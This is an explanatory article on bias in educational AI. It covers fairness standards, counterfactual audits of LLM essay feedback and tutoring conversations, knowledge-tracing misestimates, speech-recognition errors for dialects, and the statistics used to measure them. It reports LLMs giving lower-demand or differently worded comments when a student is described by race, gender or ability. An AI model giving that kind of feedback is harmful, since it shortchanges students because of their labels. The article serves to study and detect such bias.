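# Bias in educational AI by learners' gender, race and perceived ability, and how it is detected

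## What counts as bias towards a learner, and how it can be tested

Educational AI is software that teaches, grades or comments on students' work. Some kinds have existed for decades, such as adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers, and tutoring systems, which choose tasks, give hints and explain mistakes to one learner at a time. Newer products use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to written instructions, or prompts. School districts across the United States are piloting LLM-based tools such as Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo, according to *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026). *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) cites a US survey in which one in four teachers already used generative AI to assess student work. Such software is biased if it systematically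 treats some learners unfairly because of who they seem to be or how able they seem.

Suppose an eighth-grader writes a letter to her principal about compulsory community service, and her teacher pastes it into an LLM and requests comments. When the teacher adds that the student exceeds the standards for the class, the LLM writes that she should answer the strongest objection to her view. When the teacher instead adds that she does not meet the standards, the LLM writes praise for her effort and corrects two commas. The letter is the same in both prompts. Tan and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 600 essays, also keeping each essay the same across prompts.

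Whether the second comment is unfair depends on what fairness should achieve, and researchers disagree, with at least three different aims in mind. A struggling writer might get more from two manageable corrections than from a demand she cannot meet. But she might also go through the whole year without anyone telling her that an argument needs to deal with objections.

### Three standards of fairness

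The simplest standard is equal treatment of equal work. If Emily and Lakisha hand in the same letter, word for word, they should get the same comment. Computer scientists call the general form of this rule individual fairness, which means that similar people should receive similar treatment. Counterfactual fairness refines this by comparing a person's actual treatment with the treatment the same person would have received as a member of another group. Suk (2026) discusses both in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*. The girls' letters are identical, but the girls may be quite different as learners, and individual fairness alone does not settle whether similar comments should depend on similar work or similar learners.

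It matters most that judgements are equally accurate across groups when software makes decisions, such as who moves on and who gets extra practice. Even defining accuracy is difficult in these cases. For example, a system might give each student in two groups of 100 either an 80% or a 20% chance of understanding fractions. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

| | Group A | Group B |
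|---|---|---|
| Students who understand fractions | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Students with a score of 80% | 50, of whom 40 understand | 20, of whom 16 understand |
| Students with a score of 20% | 50, of whom 10 understand | 80, of whom 16 understand |
| Students who understand but have the low score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

In both groups, 80% of the students with an 80% score understand fractions, which statisticians call calibration. But a student in group B who understands fractions has a 50% chance of being given remedial exercises, compared with 20% in group A.

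Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, measure the gap by averaging each group's scores among the people who actually have the quality being predicted. In the example, students who understand fractions average 68% in group A and 50% in group B. They prove that a calibrated score cannot make the two groups' averages equal both among students who understand fractions and among those who don't, unless the groups have equal shares of students who understand them or the predictions are perfect.

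That result is limited in scope: *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to keep a score calibrated while equalising, between groups, the error rates of the yes-or-no decision that accompanies it. The paper applies this method to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. A school that cares mainly about which learners are assigned remedial exercises could try the same method.

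Then there is equal benefit to learning, which is a standard for results. Cohen, Steele and Ross ran two studies in which Black and White students received critical feedback. When the criticism came alone, Black students rated the evaluator as more biased than White students did and reported less motivation for the task. When it came with a statement of high standards and an assurance that the student could reach them, Black students responded as positively as White students, and both groups identified more with the relevant skills and careers. So identical criticism had unequal effects. But the remedy was also identical for both groups, which means that equal treatment and equal benefit need not conflict if the common treatment is a good one. (The studies measured motivation and attitudes. Whether anyone wrote better afterwards is a further matter.)

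In other cases the standards do conflict. A student who moved to the country last year asks a tutoring system why the moon has phases. She may need short sentences and common words, which a rule of identical answers would not allow. But if the simpler answer also leaves out the geometry of sun, earth and moon, she can read it but learns less from it. If she has in fact spoken English all her life and the software guessed otherwise from her surname, the simplified reply fails by any of the standards.

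Suk argues that giving each learner what that learner needs does not necessarily close gaps between groups. Most personalised systems aim instead for the best average result or, in adaptive testing, a more precise estimate of ability. Suk expects no systematic effect on the gaps, which may shrink, grow or stay the same. She adds that defining equity as the reduction of gaps is itself a value commitment.

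All three standards compare learners with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers complaints that a person was not treated as she should be, regardless of how others were treated. A tutor that gives every student the same useless hint treats them equally, so an audit of bias cannot replace a test of whether the software teaches well.

### How information about a learner reaches the software

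An explicit cue is a direct statement of a learner's characteristics, such as gender, race or disability. A teacher can type that a student has a learning disability, or a school's database can supply the information automatically. Tan and colleagues describe databases that link test scores, attendance and disciplinary records with gender, race and socioeconomic status, which is enough for a detailed learner profile. An explicit cue may be wrong, or it may be true but irrelevant to the task.

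A learner's name and writing contain implicit cues, which are information that nobody meant to provide. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, reports that LLMs associate certain names, dialects and identity markers with particular traits, occupations and behaviours. If a student mentions her brother's quinceañera duties or writes "he don't", a model may infer something about her background, correctly or not. A school cannot prevent this by deleting demographic data from its records.

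Finally, software can estimate ability from past answers. An adaptive test updates its estimate after every question and uses it to set the difficulty of the next one. The estimate can be biased even if gender and race are never mentioned, because it may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Treating equal answers equally does little to prevent this. If a speech recogniser makes more errors with one accent, the software can underrate children with that accent even when it applies the same rule to every transcript.

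### What teachers do

LLMs learn from text that people wrote, and Tan and colleagues argue that LLMs' biases resemble those of teachers. Research on teachers therefore gives some idea of what to look for in LLMs. It also provides a standard of comparison, since the realistic alternative to a biased program is often a tired teacher with many essays to mark.

Bias can also take the form of lenient feedback. The psychologist Kent Harber and his collaborators have shown repeatedly since 1998 that white evaluators give minority students more praise and less criticism than they give white students for equivalent work, a pattern called positive feedback bias. *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (Harber, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) tested for it in working teachers. According to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, 113 white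 middle and high school teachers from two districts in the New York area commented on a bad essay that the researchers had written. Some teachers believed that the author was Black, some Latino and some white, and all believed that the student would read their comments. Teachers were more lenient with the supposed Latino student whether or not they had support from colleagues and administrators at their school, but with the supposed Black student only if they lacked that support. Because the study used only one essay, and a poor one, it does not show how teachers respond to good work.

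Harber's earlier measures combined praise and criticism into a single score. Croft (2011), in *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, separated them with two highlighter pens. Undergraduates at the University of British Columbia used blue to mark passages that needed improvement and yellow to mark good ones. They believed they would discuss the essays with the high school students who wrote them. Croft measured the highlighting in centimetres.

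*The feedback withholding bias* (Croft and Schmader, 2012) reports two experiments in which evaluators held back criticism from a supposedly minority author. Its main result is that, in both, this was strongest among people who felt pressure to appear unprejudiced without much personal conviction behind it. The first experiment, with 52 white participants, found no overall difference between a supposedly Aboriginal author and a white one. In the second, 62 white and Asian participants marked an average of 35.0 centimetres of faults for a supposedly Black author, about a quarter less than the 46.5 they marked for a white one. Praise, overall ratings and scores out of 100 did not differ, so checking only the grades would have missed the bias. The samples were small and the evaluators were students, so the quarter is a rough figure for one group of undergraduates.

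The audience seems to matter too. Croft notes that people who report only to an experimenter, and not to the student, tend to be too harsh. In a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross, participants watched a girl playing in either a run-down playground or a smart park. Those who saw only this rated her ability the same in either setting. Those who also saw her take a test, with mixed results, rated her lower if they thought she was poor. The stereotype affected ratings only when participants had an ambiguous performance to interpret, and most student essays are ambiguous in this way. An LLM has no reputation to protect, so the human explanation for withheld criticism cannot carry over directly. But it may have learned the habit from text, so it makes sense to test comments addressed to a student separately from grades reported to a teacher.

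*Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) distinguishes biased judgement, which changes how a teacher sees a student's work, from a self-fulfilling prophecy, which changes what the student actually achieves. A teacher's expectation may also come true simply because it was accurate.

In the famous Pygmalion study of 1968, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, were about to bloom. Those pupils gained more in IQ than their classmates, mainly in the early grades. Critics found that five of the "bloomers" had very odd jumps in score, such as 17 to 110 and 133 to 202, and that the difference disappears without those five. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) recounts that Rosenthal found no effect when he tried to repeat the result at another school. About a third of later attempts succeeded. Critics took that for failure, but defenders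 replied that chance alone would produce about one success in twenty. A 1978 analysis of 345 studies, in classrooms and elsewhere, largely settled that expectations have an effect, with an average size equal to a correlation of about .30.

Researchers still dispute how much teachers' expectations affect pupils' achievement in ordinary classrooms. Those who studied real teachers' own expectations and controlled for pupils' earlier achievement typically found standardised coefficients of .1 to .2. Jussim attributes two thirds to three quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement to the accuracy of teachers' expectations, and the rest to self-fulfilling prophecy. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, conclude from 35 years of research that the effects are typically small and may fade rather than build up, but that powerful effects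 may occur among students from stigmatised groups. Jussim also reports that diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" strongly shape teachers' expectations, and that large minorities of students carry the wrong label.

Rubie-Davies and Hattie take the opposite view in their 2025 review, *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*. They use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They cite an average *d* of 0.58 across nine meta-analyses, and differences of 0.85 to 0.92 between contrasting types of teacher, such as those who accept stereotypes about pupils and those who do not.

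The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. A correlation of .30 converts to a *d* of roughly 0.6, so the average that Rubie-Davies and Hattie cite is about what the 1978 analysis found, while coefficients of .1 to .2 correspond very roughly to 0.2 to 0.4. The figures above 0.8 compare contrasting kinds of teacher and come from only three research programmes, one of them Rubie-Davies's own. The smaller numbers look like the better guide for a typical teacher, because they allow for expectations that were correct, but they may be far too low for a stigmatised pupil with a rigid teacher. None of these numbers is an estimate for software. Jussim observes that teachers are harder to mislead later in the year, once they know their pupils, which suggests a reason for concern about software, because a label in a learner profile still goes into the prompt at the end of the year.

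### The logic of a counterfactual audit

Records of ordinary use cannot show whether a program is biased in the sense of treating learners unequally. Girls may get longer comments than boys, for example, because they wrote longer essays. Suk argues more generally that comparing groups can reveal a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. Writing about test questions, she considers the effect of group membership on a result legitimate when it runs through ability and unfair when it is direct.

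In a counterfactual audit, researchers rule out ability as the reason for different outputs. They keep the work or question the same, change only the learner's apparent identity, and compare the outputs. If the comments differ systematically, the change in apparent identity caused the difference.

It is awkward to test people by showing them the same work under different descriptions of the writer. Harber needed different teachers for each description, since nobody would comment on the same essay three times without becoming suspicious. Croft's participants each read several essays, which had to be equally good. Nine undergraduates had rated the essays as equivalent beforehand, but participants in the first experiment consistently preferred one about Alcatraz. The comparison remained valid only because Croft had rotated the supposed writers among the essays. An LLM that keeps no memory between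 requests can comment on the same essay under any number of descriptions.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single comments to whole tutoring conversations. Five LLM tutors each taught mathematics, physics and chemistry questions to a simulated student, itself an LLM with a fixed prompt. In the explicit version, the tutor's prompt contained a sentence such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class", and in the implicit version it contained only a name. The researchers then compared, question by question, how often each tutor did things such as spot mistakes, give away answers and break problems into steps. Because the simulated student may also behave differently, they ran a further version that varied the gender in the student's prompt and the tutor's prompt independently, to see which produced a gap.

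A baseline with no description of the learner makes the result easier to interpret. For example, if comments average 100 words for boys and 80 for girls, a baseline of 100 would show that the word "female" shortened the comments, while a baseline of 80 would show that the word "male" lengthened them. A developer would look for the cause in different places in these two cases, even though the gap is the same.

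Two comments may also differ by chance. LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt, sent twice, produces two different texts. For some measures, such as which group gets longer comments, these random differences fall on both sides and average towards zero over several hundred essays. They do not cancel out in the measure Du and colleagues use, which converts each comment into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and computes the distance between two comments. A distance cannot be negative, so the average stays above zero however many essays there are. An auditor who overlooked this could report "different feedback for boys and girls" from a program that ignores gender entirely. As a control, Du and colleagues sent 300 essays again unchanged. The distance between those pairs of comments shows how much the model varies by itself, and only a larger distance,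 or a consistent direction, counts as evidence of bias.

Such an audit tests only for equal treatment. It cannot show whether the simpler comment was better for a particular learner, and the typed descriptions may not resemble anything that happens in schools.

### Reading the numbers

It is easy to confuse whether a reported gap is statistically significant with whether it is large enough to matter. By convention, a gap is significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With enough essays, almost any real difference is significant by this standard, even a difference of half a word.

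Effect size measures how large the difference between groups is. If comments for one group average 120 words and for another 110, and the spread (the standard deviation) is 50 words, Cohen's *d* is 10 divided by 50, or 0.2, and the two groups overlap almost completely. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen comment from the favoured group is longer than one from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That figure rises to 64% at a *d* of 0.5 and 71% at 0.8. An individual student would not notice a *d* of 0.2, but it might reasonably matter to a school system with a million essays.

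Zhao and colleagues use a related measure suited to paired comparisons. They rank the differences between paired conversations by size, add up the ranks favouring each group, and divide the gap between the two sums by their total, which gives a result from −1 to 1. They treat 0.10, where 55% of the total weight favours one group and 45% the other, as the point where a difference starts to matter in practice. They calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for each estimate by resampling the questions 1,000 times, and they record a fairness violation when the interval excludes zero.

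One in twenty such intervals will exclude zero by chance, and audits usually make many comparisons. Five tutors, three subjects and nine measures make 135 comparisons for gender alone, so about seven "violations" should appear even if every tutor is fair. A correction for multiple comparisons reduces the number of these false alarms. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of 100 tests has to reach 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues apply it when they compare the three income levels with one another. For two-group contrasts such as gender, they count a violation whenever the interval excludes zero, so a single violation there deserves little weight.

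The correction sets a threshold so strict that it also hides small, real differences. A gap that falls short of it is unproven, but learners may still have been treated unequally. Repeated results are often a better guide. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for cues about language and immigration than for cues about gender and income, and a pattern like that across several tutors and many measures is much harder to attribute to chance than any one of the 135 results.

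## Tutoring software that estimates skill from answers and speech

After every answer, mathematics tutoring software has to decide whether the student needs another problem of the same kind or can move on. Many tutoring systems base this decision on Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method Corbett and Anderson published in 1994. One of them, Carnegie Learning's MATHia, is used by over 600,000 students each year, according to *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024). The calculation uses only right and wrong answers, never a name, gender or race, but it can still serve some students worse than others.

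### How the estimate changes with each answer

Knowledge tracing assumes that a student either knows a skill, such as adding fractions, or does not. For each student and skill, the software stores one number, L, the probability that the student knows the skill. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) describes the four parameters used to calculate L. The first is its starting value. The slip rate, S, is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly. The guess rate, G, is the chance that a student who doesn't know it answers correctly, and the learning rate, T, is the chance that such a student learns it while working on a problem.

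Each answer changes L in two steps. First the software applies Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the answer would be from a student who knows the skill and from one who does not:

After a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Then it allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

New L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

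Suppose L starts at 0.4, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. After a right answer, the first step gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the second raises this to 0.775. After a wrong answer, the first step gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, and the second raises this to about 0.17, so one answer makes a large difference to L. Tutors typically declare mastery at 0.95, which this student reaches after three right answers in a row (0.775, 0.945, 0.989).

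Designers also choose what counts as a right answer. In MATHia's records, an answer counts as right only if the student gives it on the first attempt without a hint, so asking for a hint lowers the skill estimate as much as a mistake does.

### One set of parameters for a mixed class

The parameters come from the answers of earlier students, and the software normally uses the same set for everyone. Corbett and Anderson saw in their own data that this gave students who made few errors more exercises than they needed. Those who made many errors got more exercises than their classmates but still too few, and they did worse on the test than the software had predicted.

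Doroudi and Brunskill measured the problem in a simulation. No student knew the skill at the start. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning it at each problem, and fast learners had a 30% chance. Fitting the parameters to 200 simulated students, each equally likely to be slow or fast, gave a learning rate of 9.6%, almost twice the true rate for slow learners and about a third of the true rate for fast ones. A simulated tutor then taught 5,000 students of each kind, stopping when it declared that a student had mastered the skill. The table compares this rule with others for ending practice. Surplus problems are those a student worked through after learning the skill.

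| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who had not learned the skill | Fast learners who had not | Surplus problems, slow | Surplus problems, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| True parameters for each kind | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

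With shared parameters, slow learners get too little practice, and about one in 18 moves on without the skill. Fast learners get too much practice, with 5.1 surplus problems instead of the 3.3 they would get with their own parameters. The second step of the calculation causes both errors. If L′ is 0.4, the shared learning rate adds 0.058, but the right amount would be 0.03 for a slow learner and 0.18 for a fast one.

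Doroudi and Brunskill warn that even a gap of five percentage points could build up where later topics depend on earlier ones. If the risks were independent across skills, 43% of slow learners would leave at least one of ten skills unlearned, compared with 3% of fast learners. Giving every student the same number of problems would still be far worse, because a teacher would have to set about 46 surplus problems per student to make the gap as small.

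Fitting separate parameters for each kind of learner nearly closes the gap in the table, but only because the simulated students learn in the way the method assumes. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improve gradually instead of going from not knowing a skill to knowing it in one step. For these students, the tutor declared mastery when slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next problem correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting separate parameters did not change this 11-point gap.

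These simulated students have no race or gender. Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that slow learning could represent a disadvantage such as poor earlier teaching, but testing whether the method misjudges actual groups of students would require real records.

### Comparing accuracy across groups

Auditors cannot directly observe whether a student knows fractions, so they usually check how well the software predicts her next answer. The software's predicted chance of a right answer is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, which in the worked example is 0.48 at the start and 0.74 after one right answer.

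The standard measure of accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the software had given a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The auditor calculates the AUC separately for each group and compares the results.

Zambrano and colleagues compared AUC across groups of 5,856 MATHia students in a school district in the northeastern United States and found almost no difference. The AUC was 0.782 for boys and 0.783 for girls, 0.783 for African American students and 0.780 for white students, and 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for everyone else. The lowest AUC for a single group was 0.769, for 132 Asian students. Combinations of characteristics differed by at most 0.033, and the highest AUC among them came from only about a dozen students.

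This may not hold everywhere. Zambrano and colleagues point out that all the students came from one district and that Carnegie Learning had long been revising problems to suit the method. A tutor with less data and less careful upkeep might do worse.

Equal AUCs are also weaker evidence of fairness than they appear, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If software underestimated every English learner's chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, the order of the predictions for that group would stay the same, and so would its AUC, but the students would get far more practice than they needed.

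*Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (Stinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's predictions with students' actual results, using two years of data from 8,549 MATHia students. It compared the weakest quarter of readers, as estimated from their first session with the program, with the rest. In the first year, the weaker readers got 68.7% of first answers right, while the software predicted 70.8%. The others got 77.6% right, and the software predicted 75.2%. The software therefore overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated the others, as Corbett and Anderson had described, with errors of about two percentage points when averaged over 50 skills. The pattern was the same but smaller in the second year.

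The gaps were larger for individual skills. Stinar and colleagues count 36 of the 50 skills as biased against weaker readers because the software predicted less mastery for them. For one skill with exponents, the gap was 26 points. But this measure counts any difference as bias, including a true one, and the weaker readers did get fewer answers right. It is more troubling that some of them may have been able to do the mathematics but misread the problem. The software would then record a reading difficulty as ignorance of exponents and assign more exponent problems. Stinar and colleagues tested reweighting, which gives some students' records more influence when the model's parameters are fitted, but it changed almost nothing. They also suggest treating reading as a separate skill in the model, which seems a better remedy.

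Newer systems replace the four parameters with a neural network that finds patterns in long sequences of answers. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, audited four such models on 15.9 million mathematics answers from the platform Eedi. All four predicted less accurately for pupils eligible for free school meals or similar support, a standard British sign of poverty. The AUC for these pupils was 1.8 to 2.3 points lower on a 100-point scale. The models showed little or no difference by gender.

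On data from the Open University, the same four models produced nearly the opposite result. Their predictions were less accurate for women, and the gap was significant in three of the four models after a correction for multiple comparisons. Neighbourhood deprivation, disability and earlier education made no significant difference. These results depended on the score an assignment needed to count as "correct". The gender gap was significant with a threshold of 70, disappeared at 60 and came back at 40, where a gap for deprivation also appeared.

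The most accurate model on Eedi also had the largest gap for poorer pupils. When Dang and colleagues removed the component that stores each question's difficulty, the extra accuracy and the extra gap both disappeared. They present this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which is a little harsh. The component raised the overall AUC by about four points and widened the gap by half a point, so predictions for poorer pupils should have improved too, but by less. Dang and colleagues do not claim that the gaps harm anyone, because they did not study the decisions a tutor would base on the predictions. The audit is also partial because 71% of the Eedi pupils have no record of whether they qualify for support.

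### When the answer is a voice

Software that teaches reading aloud has to judge from a recording whether a child read a word correctly, and it can get this wrong before it starts to estimate the child's skill. Mathematics tutoring software does not need this step because it records exactly what the student types.

A seven-year-old who speaks African American English may read "cold" from the screen so that it sounds close to "coal", because speakers of this dialect often drop the last consonant of such words. She has read it correctly. The software splits the recording into short slices, calculates which speech sounds each slice resembles and compares the result with the printed word. If few of the recordings used to develop it came from children who talk as she does, the missing *d* counts heavily against her and the software marks the word wrong. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African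 American English* (2025) cites a study in which dropped consonants of this kind were the most frequent dialect feature behind recognition errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) explains that an error on one word can also cause errors on the next, because recognisers use neighbouring words as context.

Reading tutors estimate skill in different ways, but the parameters from the worked example give an idea of the effect. If the software wrongly rejects the girl's first word, her estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.17 when it should have risen to 0.775. If it accepts two words and rejects only the third, her estimate drops from 0.945 to 0.716, and she needs five words to reach mastery instead of three. A single error only delays her, but a dialect is regular, so the software may also reject "fast", "hand" and "left". If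 it rejects every such word, her estimate settles at about 0.11, and she will go on practising final consonants until an adult steps in.

This is another form of the mixed-class problem. If a child slips on 10% of the words she knows, and the software rejects 10% of the words she reads correctly, her effective slip rate is 19%. A tutor that uses a class average of 10% will treat too many of her rejected words as evidence that she can't read them.

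### Error rates by group

The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Most comparisons between groups use adults. In a 2020 test by Koenecke and colleagues, five commercial systems had roughly twice the word error rate for speakers of African American English, even when speakers said the same phrases. Wassink and colleagues compared four ethnic dialects from the Pacific Northwest and also found higher error rates for speakers of African American English, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*. The software is less accurate in general on children's speech, which developers still rarely use for training, according to a research note from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). The note's own classroom recordings show weaknesses in recognition by both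 age and race.

Those results come from systems that transcribe open-ended speech, whereas a reading tutor already has the text. Much of the evidence on reading tutors comes from the companies that make them. Amira is an important case because New Mexico requires schools to test their youngest pupils' reading with it three times a year, though districts may now choose an alternative, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. The table shows the share of words on which Amira and human scorers disagree, calculated from the agreement rates in Amira Learning's *Delivering Equity* (2026).

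| Children | Words on which Amira and human scorers disagree |
|---|---|
| *Company's test recordings* | |
| African American | 4.4% |
| English learners | 4.9% |
| Other US students | 5.0% |
| International students | 5.8% |
| *Texas school district, spring 2026* | |
| English as first language | 2.8% |
| Another first language | 4.2% |

On Amira Learning's test recordings, the software is slightly more accurate for African American children than for the others, which is very different from the results for adults and general-purpose recognisers. But in the Texas figures, disagreements were 50% more common among children with another first language. The company describes this difference as within the noise for studies of this kind, but gives no confidence interval. The comparison covers about 295,000 words, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the errors are heavily concentrated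 in a few recordings.

Software can easily reach high agreement with human scorers when most children read well. In a Dutch study, *Automatic Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics* (2023), children misread only 2.8% of words, so a program that accepted every word would have agreed with the human scorers 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Amira's kappa in Texas was 0.71 for children with English as a first language and 0.68 for the others, so the software does much better than accepting every word. But both kappa and plain agreement combine two kinds of error, marking correct words wrong and marking misread words right, and only the first makes a good reader look weak.

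The company's other evidence has similar gaps. It reports that, in every group, the software's counts of words read correctly per minute correlate with human scorers' counts at 0.99 or higher. The correlation among English learners would be just as high if the software took five words a minute off each of their scores. Amira Learning also checks for test items that are harder for one group than for another at the same overall ability, and finds that no more than 5% are. But if the software lowered a child's score on every item, this check would compare her with weaker readers, and each item would look fair.

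When New Mexico replaced a keyboard-based test with Amira, the share of English learners flagged as struggling fell from 54% to 40%, and the share of other pupils fell from 29% to 24%. This counts against the idea that voice scoring severely penalises English learners. But the two tests differ in other ways besides the use of speech, and Amira Learning itself says the comparison does not prove that voice scoring is unbiased.

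Amira Learning's main argument is that its software is designed not to penalize accents. The software looks for reading errors in a known text, and the people who label its training data are told not to count a consistent feature of a child's accent as an error. A Spanish speaker who says *h* for *j*, for example, should not be marked down. Curriculum Associates, another company in this field, takes the same position and gives the example of a bilingual child who pronounces the vowel in "bit" more like the Spanish *i*. It adds that the teacher should be able to overrule the software.

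This is the right aim, but Amira Learning acknowledges that its software does not completely discount accent or dialect when the result is indistinguishable from a reading error. One example is "cold" read as "coal", where a human listener might not be able to tell from that one word either. Judging sounds instead of whole words does not by itself remove the difficulty. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two recognisers that transcribe speech sounds, and in a comparison of accents within the United States, both made the most errors with non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia. Those recognisers did not have the text in advance, so Amira may well do better. An independent test on children's recordings that counted wrongly rejected words separately for each dialect would settle the question.

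### Misestimates and stereotypes

A tutor that uses one set of parameters for everyone gives Emily and Lakisha the same estimate if they type the same answers. A counterfactual audit that swapped their names would find no difference, even if the software regularly misestimated one student's skill because its parameters fit other students better or because it misrecognised her speech. This kind of statistical error differs from a stereotype, which changes how the same answer counts based on the group the student seems to belong to.

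Trying to correct a misestimate can introduce a stereotype. Suppose a developer finds that poorer pupils are less likely to know fractions beforehand, and sets the initial probability that a pupil knows them at 0.2 for poorer pupils and 0.4 for everyone else. Predictions may well improve on average, but a poor pupil who knows fractions begins with a lower estimate than a richer classmate who knows them equally well. Parameters fitted to each student's own answers avoid this, though they take time to become accurate.

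A low starting estimate loses its influence quickly. After three right answers, the two pupils' estimates are 0.97 and 0.99, and both pupils move on. The effect of separate learning rates would not fade, because the software applies them after every answer.

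## Essay feedback that changed with the student's description

An LLM's comments on an essay depend on everything in the prompt, including a sentence such as "the student is Black", which knowledge tracing has no input for. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan and colleagues used 600 eighth-grade essays to measure how much such a sentence changes the comments.

### One essay, thirteen prompts

The essays come from PERSUADE, a research collection of student writing. The students argued about whether schools should require community service or whether aliens created a hill on Mars, according to The Hechinger Report. Tan and colleagues gave every essay to four LLMs: Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and larger Llama-3.3 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and newer GPT-4o.

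The baseline prompt asked for comments that would help the student revise and gave no information about the student. Twelve other prompts each added one short description of the student: Black, Hispanic, Asian or White; female or male; above or below academic standards; motivated or unmotivated; an English language learner; or a student with a learning disability. Running all 13 prompts on 600 essays with four models produced 31,200 sets of comments.

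To compare the comments, the researchers adapted a method called Marked Words. Linguists call a social category "marked" when people tend to name it and "unmarked" when they assume it without saying so. American texts, for example, often mention that a person is Black but seldom that a person is white. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people, and looked for words that distinguished each marked group from the unmarked one. Many of these words were complimentary, such as "independent", which appeared only in descriptions of women. Existing lists of stereotypes missed many of these words. The method therefore suits essay feedback, where bias is more likely to appear as an odd compliment than as an insult.

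### Finding the words that differ

The simplest way to compare two sets of comments is to count how often each word appears in each set. But subtracting the two frequencies gives too much weight to very common words, and dividing them gives too much weight to very rare ones. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows both problems with US Senate speeches about abortion. A Republican's odds of using the word "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for "baby", although April has nothing to do with abortion.

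In their solution, the analyst first adds some imaginary uses of each word to both groups' counts, in proportion to how common the word is in general. Statisticians call these additions a Dirichlet prior. They bring the two groups' rates for each word closer together, so a word stands out only when there is a good deal of real evidence. The analyst then divides the remaining difference between the groups by its likely random error.

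Let *a* and *b* be the number of times a word appears in the two groups, *A* and *B* the total number of words in each group, *p* the imaginary uses of this word and *P* the imaginary uses of all words together. The log-odds difference is:

d = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

and the z-score is approximately:

z = d / √[1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)]

Suppose the comments for students described as Black and those for students described as White total 50,000 words each, and the analyst adds 10,000 imaginary words to each set. The counts below are invented.

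| Word | Uses, "Black" | Uses, "White" | Imaginary uses added to each | Log-odds difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| powerful | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| orchestra | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.40 | 1.3 |
| the | 2,500 | 2,450 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

For "powerful", the adjusted counts are 70 and 30, so the odds are about 2.33 times as high for Black students. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, and the random error is the square root of 1/70 + 1/30, or 0.22. Dividing 0.85 by 0.22 gives a z-score of 3.9. "Orchestra" has a much larger log-odds difference, but its z-score is low because it appears only three times. "The" appears 50 more times for Black students, which is a normal difference for such a common word.

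Tan and colleagues counted a word as distinctive if its z-score was above 1.96 or below −1.96, which should happen for one word in 20 when there is no real difference. They compared feedback across student descriptions: Black, Hispanic and Asian with White, female with male, unmotivated with motivated, and low achievement with high achievement. English learners and students with learning disabilities had no opposite description, so they compared these with the baseline. The published lists include only words that were distinctive in more than one model. The researchers then sorted the top 20 words for each description by hand, based on whether they were used to judge the writing, set the tone or discuss the content.

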